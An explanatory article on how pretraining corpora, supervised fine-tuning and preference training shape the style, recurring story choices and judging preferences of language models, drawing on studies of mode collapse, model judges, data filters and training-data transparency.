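# Cultural taste in language models: how training text shapes the style, humour and viewpoint of what they write

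## How training gives a language model a way of writing

Large language models learn from large amounts of text to continue any text a user supplies. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them, and people ask these chatbots for stories, jokes and letters as well as for facts. There are many good ways to answer a request like "tell me a story", but chatbots' answers vary much less. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, the software engineer Daniel May tried the request early in 2026 on several chatbots, including Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, and often got similar openings about lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers. A recurring character, Elias Thorne, is sometimes a lighthouse keeper and sometimes a clockmaker or a librarian, and he now also appears in self-published books on Amazon. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*,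 Hamilton and Mimno (2026) counted the pattern across 20,000 stories. In November, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) reported in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* that 20 models writing in four languages used the same few names. When the models named characters as usual, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average.

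A model's *default output* is what it writes when the request leaves style and content open. Regularities in this output, such as lighthouses that nobody requested, raise the question of whether a language model has taste. Taste here means a stable pattern of preference among alternatives that are all acceptable, shown in judging or in writing. Explaining where such a pattern could come from requires a rough understanding of how the models produce text and what happens to them in training.

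### Choosing the next word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one ("word" will do for both here). From the text so far it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Suppose the text is "The old man had spent his life as a" and only four continuations matter. With invented numbers:

| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
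|---|---|---|---|
| fisherman | 40% | 53% | 33% |
| teacher | 30% | 30% | 28% |
| carpenter | 20% | 13% | 23% |
| clockmaker | 10% | 3% | 16% |

The program draws one word at random according to these odds, a step called *sampling*, then adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next word. Early draws strongly affect what follows. Once the text contains "clockmaker", gears and workshops become more likely, along with anything else that tends to appear around clockmakers in the text the model learned from.

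*Temperature* is a setting that controls how often the program draws less likely options. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots. At a temperature close to zero, the old man is a fisherman every time. The fisherman is the most likely option at every temperature, because the order of the options comes from training and temperature doesn't change it.

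### Pre-training

In the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model guesses each next word in its *pre-training corpus*. After each batch of guesses, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the words that actually came next more probable. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pre-training run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then another 100 billion chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge.

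Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer the user. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and a note on the 2009 calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

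A base model can write in many styles, and the opening text largely determines which one it uses. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first part of published short stories to four successive versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and had each version finish them. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's endings varied in style from one story to the next about six times as much as the human endings did. A classifier also labelled about 47% of the base model's sentences as expressing conflict, compared with about 20% in the originals. Li and colleagues think emotionally charged genres are over-represented on the web. If they are right, the training text had already skewed the model's fiction towards conflict before it was trained to be an assistant.

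### Imitating sample answers

All later training is called *post-training*. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict the next word, but from requests paired with good answers. It learns to answer requests, and it also picks up the style of whoever wrote the answers, which is often another model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned at this stage from about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A mannerism can therefore pass from one company's model to another's even if it was never common in human prose.

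In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the stories written by two small open model families more predictable. They had the model from each training stage write stories, then used the other family's base model to measure the average surprise of the words (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each one). Average surprise was 24.9% lower for stories written after SFT than for base-model stories in the Zephyr family, and 9.2% lower in the OLMo-2 family. The preference training that followed did not lower it further.

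### Training on preferences

The next stage uses *preference data*, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request, in which a person or a model has marked one answer as better. There are two common ways to learn from these pairs.

The older method trains a second model, the *reward model*, to give a higher score to the answer a rater marked as better. In the standard formulation, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a rater would pick the higher-scoring answer, so a one-point gap means a 73% chance. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty helps keep the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

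Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it was before this training. Many recent models, including Olmo 3, are then trained further with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

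Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style. Supervised fine-tuning corrects the model word by word toward one particular answer, whereas preference training works on whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid. The model can therefore turn whatever tone, length or warmth raters tend to like into a general habit, and it can also pick up habits that nobody meant to reward.

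OpenAI accidentally trained ChatGPT to overuse the word "goblin". Mentions rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the company traced them to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality. One reward signal had scored answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins above similar answers that didn't. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate in other responses. The habit also spread beyond that personality. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes the company's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded tic elsewhere, particularly when developers reuse the model's answers as sample answers or preference data. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data,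 according to its own *Where the goblins came from*. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its goblin rate went up again.

A quieter mechanism needs no faulty signal at all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters like familiar text, and that this alone narrows what a model writes. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and asked whether the more typical answer, meaning the one a base model found more probable, still got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to. The weight on typicality, α, came out at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. They then worked out what a perfectly executed round of preference training would do with such ratings. Among answers of equal merit, the trained model's probabilities π follow

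$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

where y is an answer and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model. If raters had no taste for the familiar, γ would be 1 and the base model's odds would survive. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. With γ at 2, the first column of the fisherman table turns into the second. The narrowing of a model's outputs to a few of the many it could produce is called *mode collapse*, and on this account it follows from ordinary human ratings faithfully applied.

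Turning the temperature back up may not undo it, because the formula concerns whole answers while the setting works on one word at a time, and the gaps between options can be enormous. In experiments where every option should have been equally likely, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that the same option came up in more than 94% of draws. On some prompts the odds in favour of the leading option were more than a million to one (log-odds above 14), and a temperature of 2 would still leave them at about 1,100 to one. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* likewise found that changes to sampling and prompting were insufficient for book reviews and computer code.

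### Which stage does the narrowing

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) can both narrow how a model might continue a story, and which has the larger effect can differ between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracks the branching factor, roughly the number of continuations still open at each step, while OLMo-2 models write stories. SFT cut it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.9% and 25.6% in the 13-billion-parameter model.

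Results from Karouzos and colleagues suggest that no single training method is to blame for the loss of variety, because the same method had quite different effects depending on the data. They compared two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same sequence of stages on different data, and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and almost nothing net after that. The general chat version was 38% below the base model after SFT and lost another 23 points at DPO. The two versions finished with 38% and 34% of the original variety, respectively. The comparison is imperfect because the chat version's SFT started from the reasoning version's SFT model, so the chat version was partly recovering from that earlier loss.

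On story prompts, 16 samples from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, and 16 from either finished model to about 2.6. Yet a *model judge*, a language model used to rate texts, chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), however, finds that preference tuning increased the variety of vocabulary and sentence structure in creative writing. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar effect on vocabulary in story prompts, where the reasoning model's words became more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning. A post-trained model can apparently write nearly the same story many times without repeating its sentences.

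### Reflection and amplification

Suppose 5% of the stories in a training corpus are set at sea. If about 5% of the stories a model writes by default are also set at sea, the model shows *reflection*, meaning the feature appears in its output about as often as in the training text. If 60% of another model's default stories are set at sea, that model shows *amplification*, here by a factor of twelve. Both models learned about the sea from the same stories, but only the first model's habits could be inferred from the corpus.

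The sharpening formula shows how a model can go from reflecting common choices to amplifying them. If the sea is the most popular setting at 5% and 95 other settings have 1% each, the sea's share rises to about 21% with γ at 2 and about 57% with γ at 3. This requires no added sea stories and no preference for them among raters, because the sea starts with five times the share of any other setting. If it started at 1.1% and the others at 1%, its share would still be about 1% with γ at 3. This kind of sharpening needs a clear front-runner, so it cannot explain why a model would favour something its base version hardly ever writes.

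A model's output can be more varied than its training data as well as less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the effective number of choices in a model's output with the number in its training data, and allows for both cases.

Any such comparison depends on which text the output is compared with. If 5% of the stories in the pre-training corpus are about the sea, but 40% of those among the sample answers used in SFT are, then a model that writes about the sea in 60% of its stories has amplified the subject twelvefold relative to the corpus and only one and a half times relative to the sample answers. The wording of the request also matters. A bare "write a story" may resemble the text around school exercises or writing contests more than it resembles novels. If the stories found with that text are full of ships, apparent amplification relative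 to the whole corpus is closer to reflection of a small part of it.

### The argument in four premises

The idea that language models have a taste of their own, and that they got it from their training text, rests on four premises:

1. Models have stable preferences among acceptable alternatives.
2. Those preferences differ from people's.
3. The preferences come from the training text.
4. The preferences shape what the models write.

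Any of these premises could be false even if the others were true. A model that picks whichever of two stories is shown first has no real preference between them. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that post-training made their models, when used as judges, more sensitive to display order and length. It also matters which people the second premise refers to. If Zhang and colleagues are right, raters themselves favour the familiar, and a model's preference may be a human one held more strongly than most people hold it.

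The third premise conflates two bodies of text, one of trillions of tokens and the other of a few million examples. It also leaves out the scores used as a reward signal in training. The goblins began with that signal, and became training text only when the model's own answers were added to the training data.

As for the fourth, training can change how a model writes without much changing which writing it prefers. In the two model families that Nik Khah and Bahreini studied, post-training clearly made the stories more predictable. But when the trained models were asked which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one was less than a percentage point stronger than that of their base versions. Because the study used only ten story prompts, the shift could be as large as about five points on the most unequal pairs, but even that would be small compared with the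 change in the writing. A model's choice between two stories is therefore weak evidence about what it will write when asked for one.

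## What it means to say a model has taste

A model has taste if it has a stable preference among acceptable alternatives, even if that preference is dull or bad. For example, a model might be asked which of two good stories is better, one about a lighthouse keeper and one about a bus driver. Neither answer is wrong, and a single pick for the lighthouse keeper is little evidence of taste. But if the model still picks the lighthouse keeper when the stories swap places and when the question becomes "Which should a magazine publish?", and does the same with a hundred similar pairs, then it has a taste for stories about lighthouse keepers.

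### What can pass for taste

Some tests of taste mostly measure competence, the kind a model shows by preferring a story to the same words in random order. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to tell good work from bad under a written rubric. Three experts compared 250 pairs of items such as posters, logos, book covers and technical diagrams, and five models that take both images and text then judged the same pairs. Outside the visual category, the experts agreed with one another on every pair, and all five models agreed with them. Pairs this easy don't test taste, because models with perfect scores on them could still disagree about every pair of book covers that experts would argue over.

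Wu and colleagues found that the pairs had another problem, because a program could usually pick the better item without looking at either one. Always answering "A" would have scored 95.6%, since the better item came first in that share of pairs. Telltale words in the file names were enough to score 91.2%. Shuffling the sides and renaming the files fixes both faults.

Nik Khah and Bahreini review earlier research on language models used as judges, which found that they tend to favour answers shown in a particular position, longer answers, their own writing and the writing of related models. Their apparent preference for their own writing may partly be a preference for any text they find easy to predict. Model judges of creative writing also agree poorly with professional writers, but much of the research on AI writing relies on them because they are cheap. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues,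 for example, a model judge nearly always chose the stories by post-trained models. Readers might well agree with those choices, but a judge that prefers familiar text would also make them.

Favouring whichever story comes first clearly isn't taste, but favouring longer stories might be, since some people do like long novels. Because longer stories also contain more description, dialogue and plot, a judge that favours only length will seem to favour these too. Researchers therefore try to compare texts of similar length, or correct for length afterwards.

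Knowing what other people like is different from having preferences of one's own. A bookseller can recommend romances without enjoying them. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026) suggests that AI systems may predict a person's aesthetic judgements better than other people can, and better than that person's own future self. Such a system could have strong preferences of its own, or none. The two are hard to separate in chatbots because preference training rewards whatever raters liked, so a model's "own" choice may be a built-in guess about raters. One test is to name a different audience in the prompt. If a model still chooses lighthouse keepers when told that its readers hate the sea, it probably isn't just predicting what they want.

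### Hume and Bourdieu

In *Of the Standard of Taste*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume treats taste as a kind of perception that picks up small qualities other people miss. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a cask. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other notices a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the emptied cask turns out to contain an old key on a leather thong. For Hume, taste improves with practice and with comparing many works. Good judges also need sound reasoning and freedom from prejudice, and he takes their joint verdict as the standard of taste.

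Critics have accused Hume of circularity, saying that he defines good art by good judges and good judges by their ability to recognise good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume has a way to identify good art without consulting the judges. Hume's essay does point to works, such as Homer's, that have outlasted changes of fashion, religion and government, but chatbots' short stories are too recent for that test.

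Hume also accepts that some differences in taste have no right answer. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable". A preference for lighthouse keepers over bus drivers is of this kind. Wu and colleagues' benchmark is about differences that do have a right answer, as in Hume's story of the key in the cask.

In *Distinction* (1984), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that much of what passes for discernment marks a person's place in society. Surveys had shown that preferences in literature, painting and music closely followed education and, to a lesser degree, social origin. Educated audiences could enjoy a work for its form, while working-class audiences wanted to be drawn into the story and disliked experiments that kept them at a distance. He wrote, "Taste classifies, and it classifies the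 classifier." If Bourdieu is right, the verdicts of Hume's good judges would mostly reflect the preferences of one class.

For a language model, Hume's account leads to tests of how much the model notices in a text, and Bourdieu's to the question of whose preferences it has absorbed. The people who wrote its training text and rated its answers had a class and schooling, even though the model has neither. Bourdieu also thought that people learn to recognise styles mostly through contact with works, without learning explicit rules, and pre-training is such contact on an enormous scale. The analogy is imperfect because a person grows up in one household, while a model is trained on text from all sorts of people and developers then choose which of its answers to reward.

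### Whether taste requires experience

One objection is that a language model can't have taste because it doesn't feel anything. Hume would probably agree. He wrote that beauty exists only in the mind that contemplates an object, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that for him reasoning cannot replace feeling. A machine without feelings might still predict which poems people will find beautiful, much as someone who has never tasted wine could learn to predict its auction prices.

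Someone who calls a film hilarious without having seen it misleads the listener. Briesen (2023), in *The Acquaintance Inference and Hybrid Expressivism*, notes that words such as "funny", "tasty" and "beautiful" generally convey that the speaker has first-hand experience of what they describe. Sauchelli, in *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics*, defends the stronger view that an adequate aesthetic judgement requires such experience. Other philosophers disagree, citing works of conceptual art, for which a description may be enough. Short stories are an odd case because a model receives every word a human reader does but may have no experience of reading them.

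A behavioural definition of taste is enough for studying what models write. Whether a chatbot enjoys lighthouses doesn't affect how many lighthouse stories it writes or how many of them are sold on Amazon. People, too, can have taste without being able to explain it. *Classes and Classifications*, the conclusion to Bourdieu's (1979) book, describes taste as an acquired disposition that works below the level of consciousness, so people can recognise things without knowing which features identify them.

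This reply can't support the idea that a model appreciates a poem, or that its praise should carry as much weight as a reader's. It also means that even a ten-line program that always picked the story with fewer adjectives would have a taste. That seems right for present purposes, because a model trained with that program as its reward signal would soon use very few adjectives.

How closely a model's judgements can match human ones is a separate, empirical question. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that aesthetic evaluation has no clearly correct answers and varies a lot between people, so it is unclear how much of it a model can learn from text.

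### Choosing the ingredients of a story

Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Style over Story*, looked for preferences by having models plan stories without writing them. They drew up 200 constraints for a story, each 15 to 20 words long, with 50 each for style, events, characters and setting. In the main version of the task, a model saw all 200 in random order without category labels, picked 20 and justified its picks. Six commercial models did this under a plain instruction, one that stressed quality and one that stressed creativity. The main estimates come from 2,880 of the study's 8,820 runs.

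The models picked style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints (95% confidence interval 1.74 to 1.82) and setting constraints 1.28 times as often. They picked character constraints about as often as event constraints. A typical set of 20 would therefore contain about seven constraints on style, five on setting and four each on events and characters. Within style, the models favoured tone and mood and rarely picked instructions to write like a particular author, which GPT-5 never picked. Among settings, cities came up 3.66 times as often as chance would predict, and the distant age of origins only 0.17 times as often.

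The preference for style barely changed between the three instructions, although the creativity instruction raised setting picks by 36% and cut character picks by 29% compared with the plain one. Many of the new settings were surreal or extraterrestrial, which Jung and colleagues read as a stock idea of what creativity looks like. Bourdieu found that educated audiences also value manner over subject, so a Bourdieusian might say the models have picked up an educated reader's taste.

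Models might choose style simply because they handle it well. Jung and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1, the model that leaned most towards style. When asked for the constraints that would be easiest to carry out, it chose style 11% less often than when asked for the ones that would most improve the story. That counts against the explanation, although GPT-4.1 may be a poor judge of what it finds easy. Models might also choose style because 20 constraints have to fit into one story, and a melancholy tone is easier to combine with other constraints than a betrayal in the second act.

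The results are good evidence for the first premise of the argument, that models have stable preferences among acceptable alternatives. They provide little evidence about whether those preferences differ from people's, since no human writers did the task. The models also planned stories but did not write them.

### Agreement with human readers

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' preferences with those of human annotators. Twenty language models answered creative-writing requests in English and Chinese, for anything from poems to advertising copy. An automated filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A score of 3 meant writing good enough to publish, 2 meant competent but predictable, and 1 meant formulaic. The researchers kept 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in which at least two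 of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least a point.

Not all of these pairs test taste. The median rejected text scored 2 in English but only 1 in Chinese, and the scoring guide lists awkward word choice as one reason for a score of 1. Choosing a 3 over a 1 may just take competence. The study is also somewhat circular, in the way Hume's critics complained about. To qualify, annotators had to criticise sample texts in line with the study's rubric, and their scores then determined which writing counted as better.

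Four reward models that directly output a score agreed with the annotators on 52.7% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Fourteen general-purpose language models, mostly from 2025, averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues contrast these results with the 95% that reward models achieve on an older benchmark about safety, factual errors and following instructions. They conclude that reward models mostly learn to spot mistakes. That seems plausible, but the 52.7% figure is questionable. One of the four models is an Nvidia model built for mathematics, and its English scores are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

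Three other reward models write out their reasoning before they decide. The best of them, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, did much better, agreeing with the annotators on 81.8% of English pairs and 73.3% of Chinese ones. These results contradict Ying and colleagues' statement that the top bilingual reward model reached only 62.5%, which they take as a sign of a ceiling on subjective tasks. The 62.5% is the English score of a different model, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, which scored 62.6% in Chinese. However, the paper's headline figure of 81.8% for reward models that reason is the best model's score in its better language. The three models average about 65% across both languages.

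A model can score low and still have taste. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on 42% of the 600 Chinese pairs, which is too far below half to be chance. If the display order was balanced, o3 had a fairly consistent preference opposite to the annotators'. This is some evidence for the second premise, that models' preferences differ from people's, at least for one model and a small group of trained annotators.

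Agreement also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80% of English poetry pairs and 34.8% of English script pairs. Ying and colleagues concluded from such differences that models rely on superficial habits specific to each genre. But the percentages imply only about 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs, so the true differences could be much smaller.

Ying and colleagues say the gaps between languages likely come from imbalances in the training text, but they didn't test this. The gaps also go in both directions, with the best reward model doing better in English and Nvidia's mathematics model doing better in Chinese. The English and Chinese pairs also differed in their requests, their annotators and the typical gap in quality within a pair. Any of these could produce a difference between languages, so the results are no evidence that the models' tastes came from their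 training text.

### Writing one way and judging another

Nik Khah and Bahreini studied two families of 7-billion-parameter models and found that post-training made their stories more predictable. Depending on the training stage, the stories were 7.0 to 9.2% less surprising per token in OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% less surprising in Zephyr. The seven model versions wrote about 200 stories each and also served as judges.

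Each version judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers ended the prompt just before the answer and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, rather than asking for a written verdict. They showed every pair in both orders, averaged the results and corrected for length. By this measure, post-training barely changed how much the models preferred the more predictable story.

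OLMo-2 slightly favoured predictable stories, by about two points on an average pair, but its base version already had this preference. Zephyr's versions slightly favoured less predictable stories or showed no preference. Even these small preferences are hard to interpret, because the two stories in each pair came from different training stages. A judge that seems to favour predictable writing might just be favouring writing from later stages.

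Before trusting any of the judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether they could tell a story from a scrambled copy of itself. The answer depended on a single word in the question:

| Judge | Preferred the intact story as "more creative" | Preferred the intact story as "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after SFT | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
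| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after SFT | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after DPO (final) | 40% | 98% |

When the question was about creativity, most of the trained judges tended to answer "A" whatever order the texts were in. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, and Nik Khah and Bahreini think it interpreted "creative" as "unusual". Asking which story was "better" worked, but even then the judges correctly identified a story written for a different prompt only 50 to 70% of the time. These models are small and old, so stronger judges may not fail in the same way. The check is still worth running, because the trained judges' answers about creativity would otherwise look like opinions.

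A follow-up experiment raises doubts about whether predictable writing is itself a taste. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked the final Zephyr model for stories that it would have less than a 10% chance of writing. The stories were no less predictable than usual. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 did make them less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs, but it also made them worse. They read four of those pairs without knowing which story was which, and gave every ordinary story 5 out of 5 and the higher-temperature ones 2, 3, 4 and 4. In the lowest-rated story, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries, and a character then asks why it is missing from the map.

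If a model can't write a story that is both surprising and coherent, its predictable stories at least partly reflect limited ability rather than a choice among acceptable alternatives. But a chatbot that sets story after story in a lighthouse can write a good one about a bus driver when asked, so the lighthouse habit is a better candidate for taste than predictability is.

A language model may favour one style when it judges writing and use another when it writes. This isn't very strange, since a critic who loves difficult novels may write plain prose. The same parameters produce the model's stories and its verdicts, but a story depends on hundreds of draws from the probabilities of the next word, while a verdict depends on the odds of "A" against "B" after a question. Training can change one a lot and barely change the other.

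A claim that a model has taste therefore needs to specify whether it means taste in writing or taste in judging. A model has taste in writing if its default output consistently leans one way when other ways would be acceptable, and taste in judging if its choices between options are similarly consistent. Jung and colleagues' constraints are evidence about judging, while Elias Thorne and his lighthouse are evidence about writing. Taste in writing is also easier to trace to its source, because researchers can count lighthouses in both the stories and the training text.

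## Whose writing is in the training text

Researchers can measure what a training corpus contains only if they have access to it, and for most chatbots they don't. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the public documentation for 41 releases of models that anyone can download. Developers adequately reported the size of the corpus for 37 of them, but the kinds of text in it for only three. The developers of those three also gave outsiders substantial access to the training data or enough information to rebuild it. Later releases are sometimes vaguer than earlier ones. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed each source and its share of the training text, but its reports on later Llamas have no equivalent list.

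Since August 2026 the European Union has enforced a rule requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The template for these summaries covers public datasets, private datasets, scraped web pages, users' data and synthetic data, meaning text that models wrote. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it requires more detail for some sources than for others, to protect trade secrets. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grades the summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 of them, plus 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the lab couldn't find one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while the summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, got an A and an A+.

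AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that, in August, no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version. Readers could not tell from such a summary how much of a chatbot's training text was romance novels.

### How a web page gets into the corpus

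Olmo 3 is one of the three exceptions. Ettinger and colleagues give this breakdown of its pre-training corpus:

| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

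Wikipedia was a main source for earlier corpora, but in this corpus it and Wikibooks together supply only about one token in 2,400. None of the sources is a collection of novels, so the fiction presumably comes mostly from web pages and includes fan fiction, stories on personal sites and out-of-copyright novels. Plot summaries and reviews would add a good deal of text about fiction.

Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages that were too short, too long or repetitive, and pages that weren't in English. (Whatever the model learned about Arabic storytelling at this stage, it learned mostly from people writing in English.) That left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates brought the number down to 9.7 billion. The developers then applied a quality filter, which they adapted from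 an earlier open dataset called DCLM:

1. They collected examples of good text from four datasets. OpenHermes-2.5 consists of requests with answers, most of them by GPT-4. ELI5 comes from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. UltraChat contains conversations that ChatGPT generated, and WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT.
2. For contrast, they took 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text.
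3. They trained a small, fast classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. The classifier gave every web page a score for how much it resembled the good examples.
5. A second classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics. Within each topic, the developers ranked the pages by score and divided them into 20 equal bands.
6. They chose how many times the pages in each band would appear in the corpus. In one example, the bottom 40% of pages drop out and the top 5% appear seven times.

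About 3.15 billion of the original documents, or one in 80, reached the model. Most of the others were spam, duplicates or text in other languages, so the quality filter removed only a small share of them. Once those were gone, though, the filter determined whether the model trained on a remaining page seven times or never.

"Quality" in this filter means resemblance to a chatbot's answer or to a patient explanation on Reddit. A guide to growing tomatoes should score well, but it is less clear how a short story would score, particularly one that leaves a lot unexplained. Ranking within topics gives stories some protection, since a story about sailors is compared with other pages on its topic and not with physics tutorials. WildChat also contains many stories by ChatGPT, so web fiction that sounds like ChatGPT may score higher than other fiction. If so, a chatbot's style can get into a new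 model's base version through the choice of human writing, before the model is trained on any sample answers.

The developers also decided how much of each topic to include. They trained many very small models on different mixtures, measured how well each did on test tasks, and used the results to predict the best mixture. That mixture had a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does, which left less room for other topics. The tests mainly covered mathematics, code and answering questions. A topic that helped a model write better dialogue would not have been given a much larger share unless it also helped with those tasks.

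### What an older filter favoured

OpenAI defined quality differently for GPT-3 (2020), training a filter to distinguish random web pages from a mixture of books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and tested it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers, which they could match with census data.

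Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each of these effects was small. Where local home values were twice as high, the average score was one percentage point higher, and all the measured features of a school and its area together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The subject of an article mattered far more. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election would score about 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

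The filter also gave Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower scores than prize-winning novels and nonfiction, and lower scores than self-published fan fiction. Its scores didn't distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones. For essays from an English-language exam, the scores depended much more on the question than on how well the student wrote.

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the filter rates the language of wealthy, urban, educated people more highly. Their results support this, but subject and genre had a stronger effect on the ratings than class did. Genre may also matter more for a model's taste in writing, since a filter that discards plays and anything with "I" or "you" in it would remove a lot of dialogue. The filter for Olmo 3 could well have the opposite bias about pronouns, because people and chatbots often call each other "you".

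Filters like these are also likely to remove text in dialect. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pre-training corpora, rebuilt the filter for Google's PaLM model, which had also used Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books as its examples of good text. The study substituted books from Project Gutenberg, most of them old enough to be out of copyright, because the original books were no longer available. Text in a living dialect has little in common with an encyclopaedia or a Victorian novel, so a classifier that works from word choice would tend to penalise it. A blunter kind of filter deletes any page containing a banned word, which presumably removes many jokes. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that this kind of filter also disproportionately removes text by and about minority groups.

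### Novels

Novels have been in the training text since the first GPT in 2018. That model and Google's BERT, from the same year, learned from BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 self-published novels with a lot of romance and fantasy. Its creators described it as free books by unpublished authors, but *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) found that it also contained *Fifty Shades of Grey*, Diana Gabaldon's *Outlander* and Dan Brown's *The Lost Symbol*.

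The first Llama model's training set included a collection called Books3. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, cite a count by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, who found that it held about 170,000 books, roughly a third of them fiction. Its fiction includes books by Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and Zadie Smith, and it has about eight times as many works of fiction as BookCorpus. Books3 is unbalanced too. In a preliminary look, Gururangan and colleagues found that its most common authors were American and British, particularly writers of romance, mysteries and children's books.

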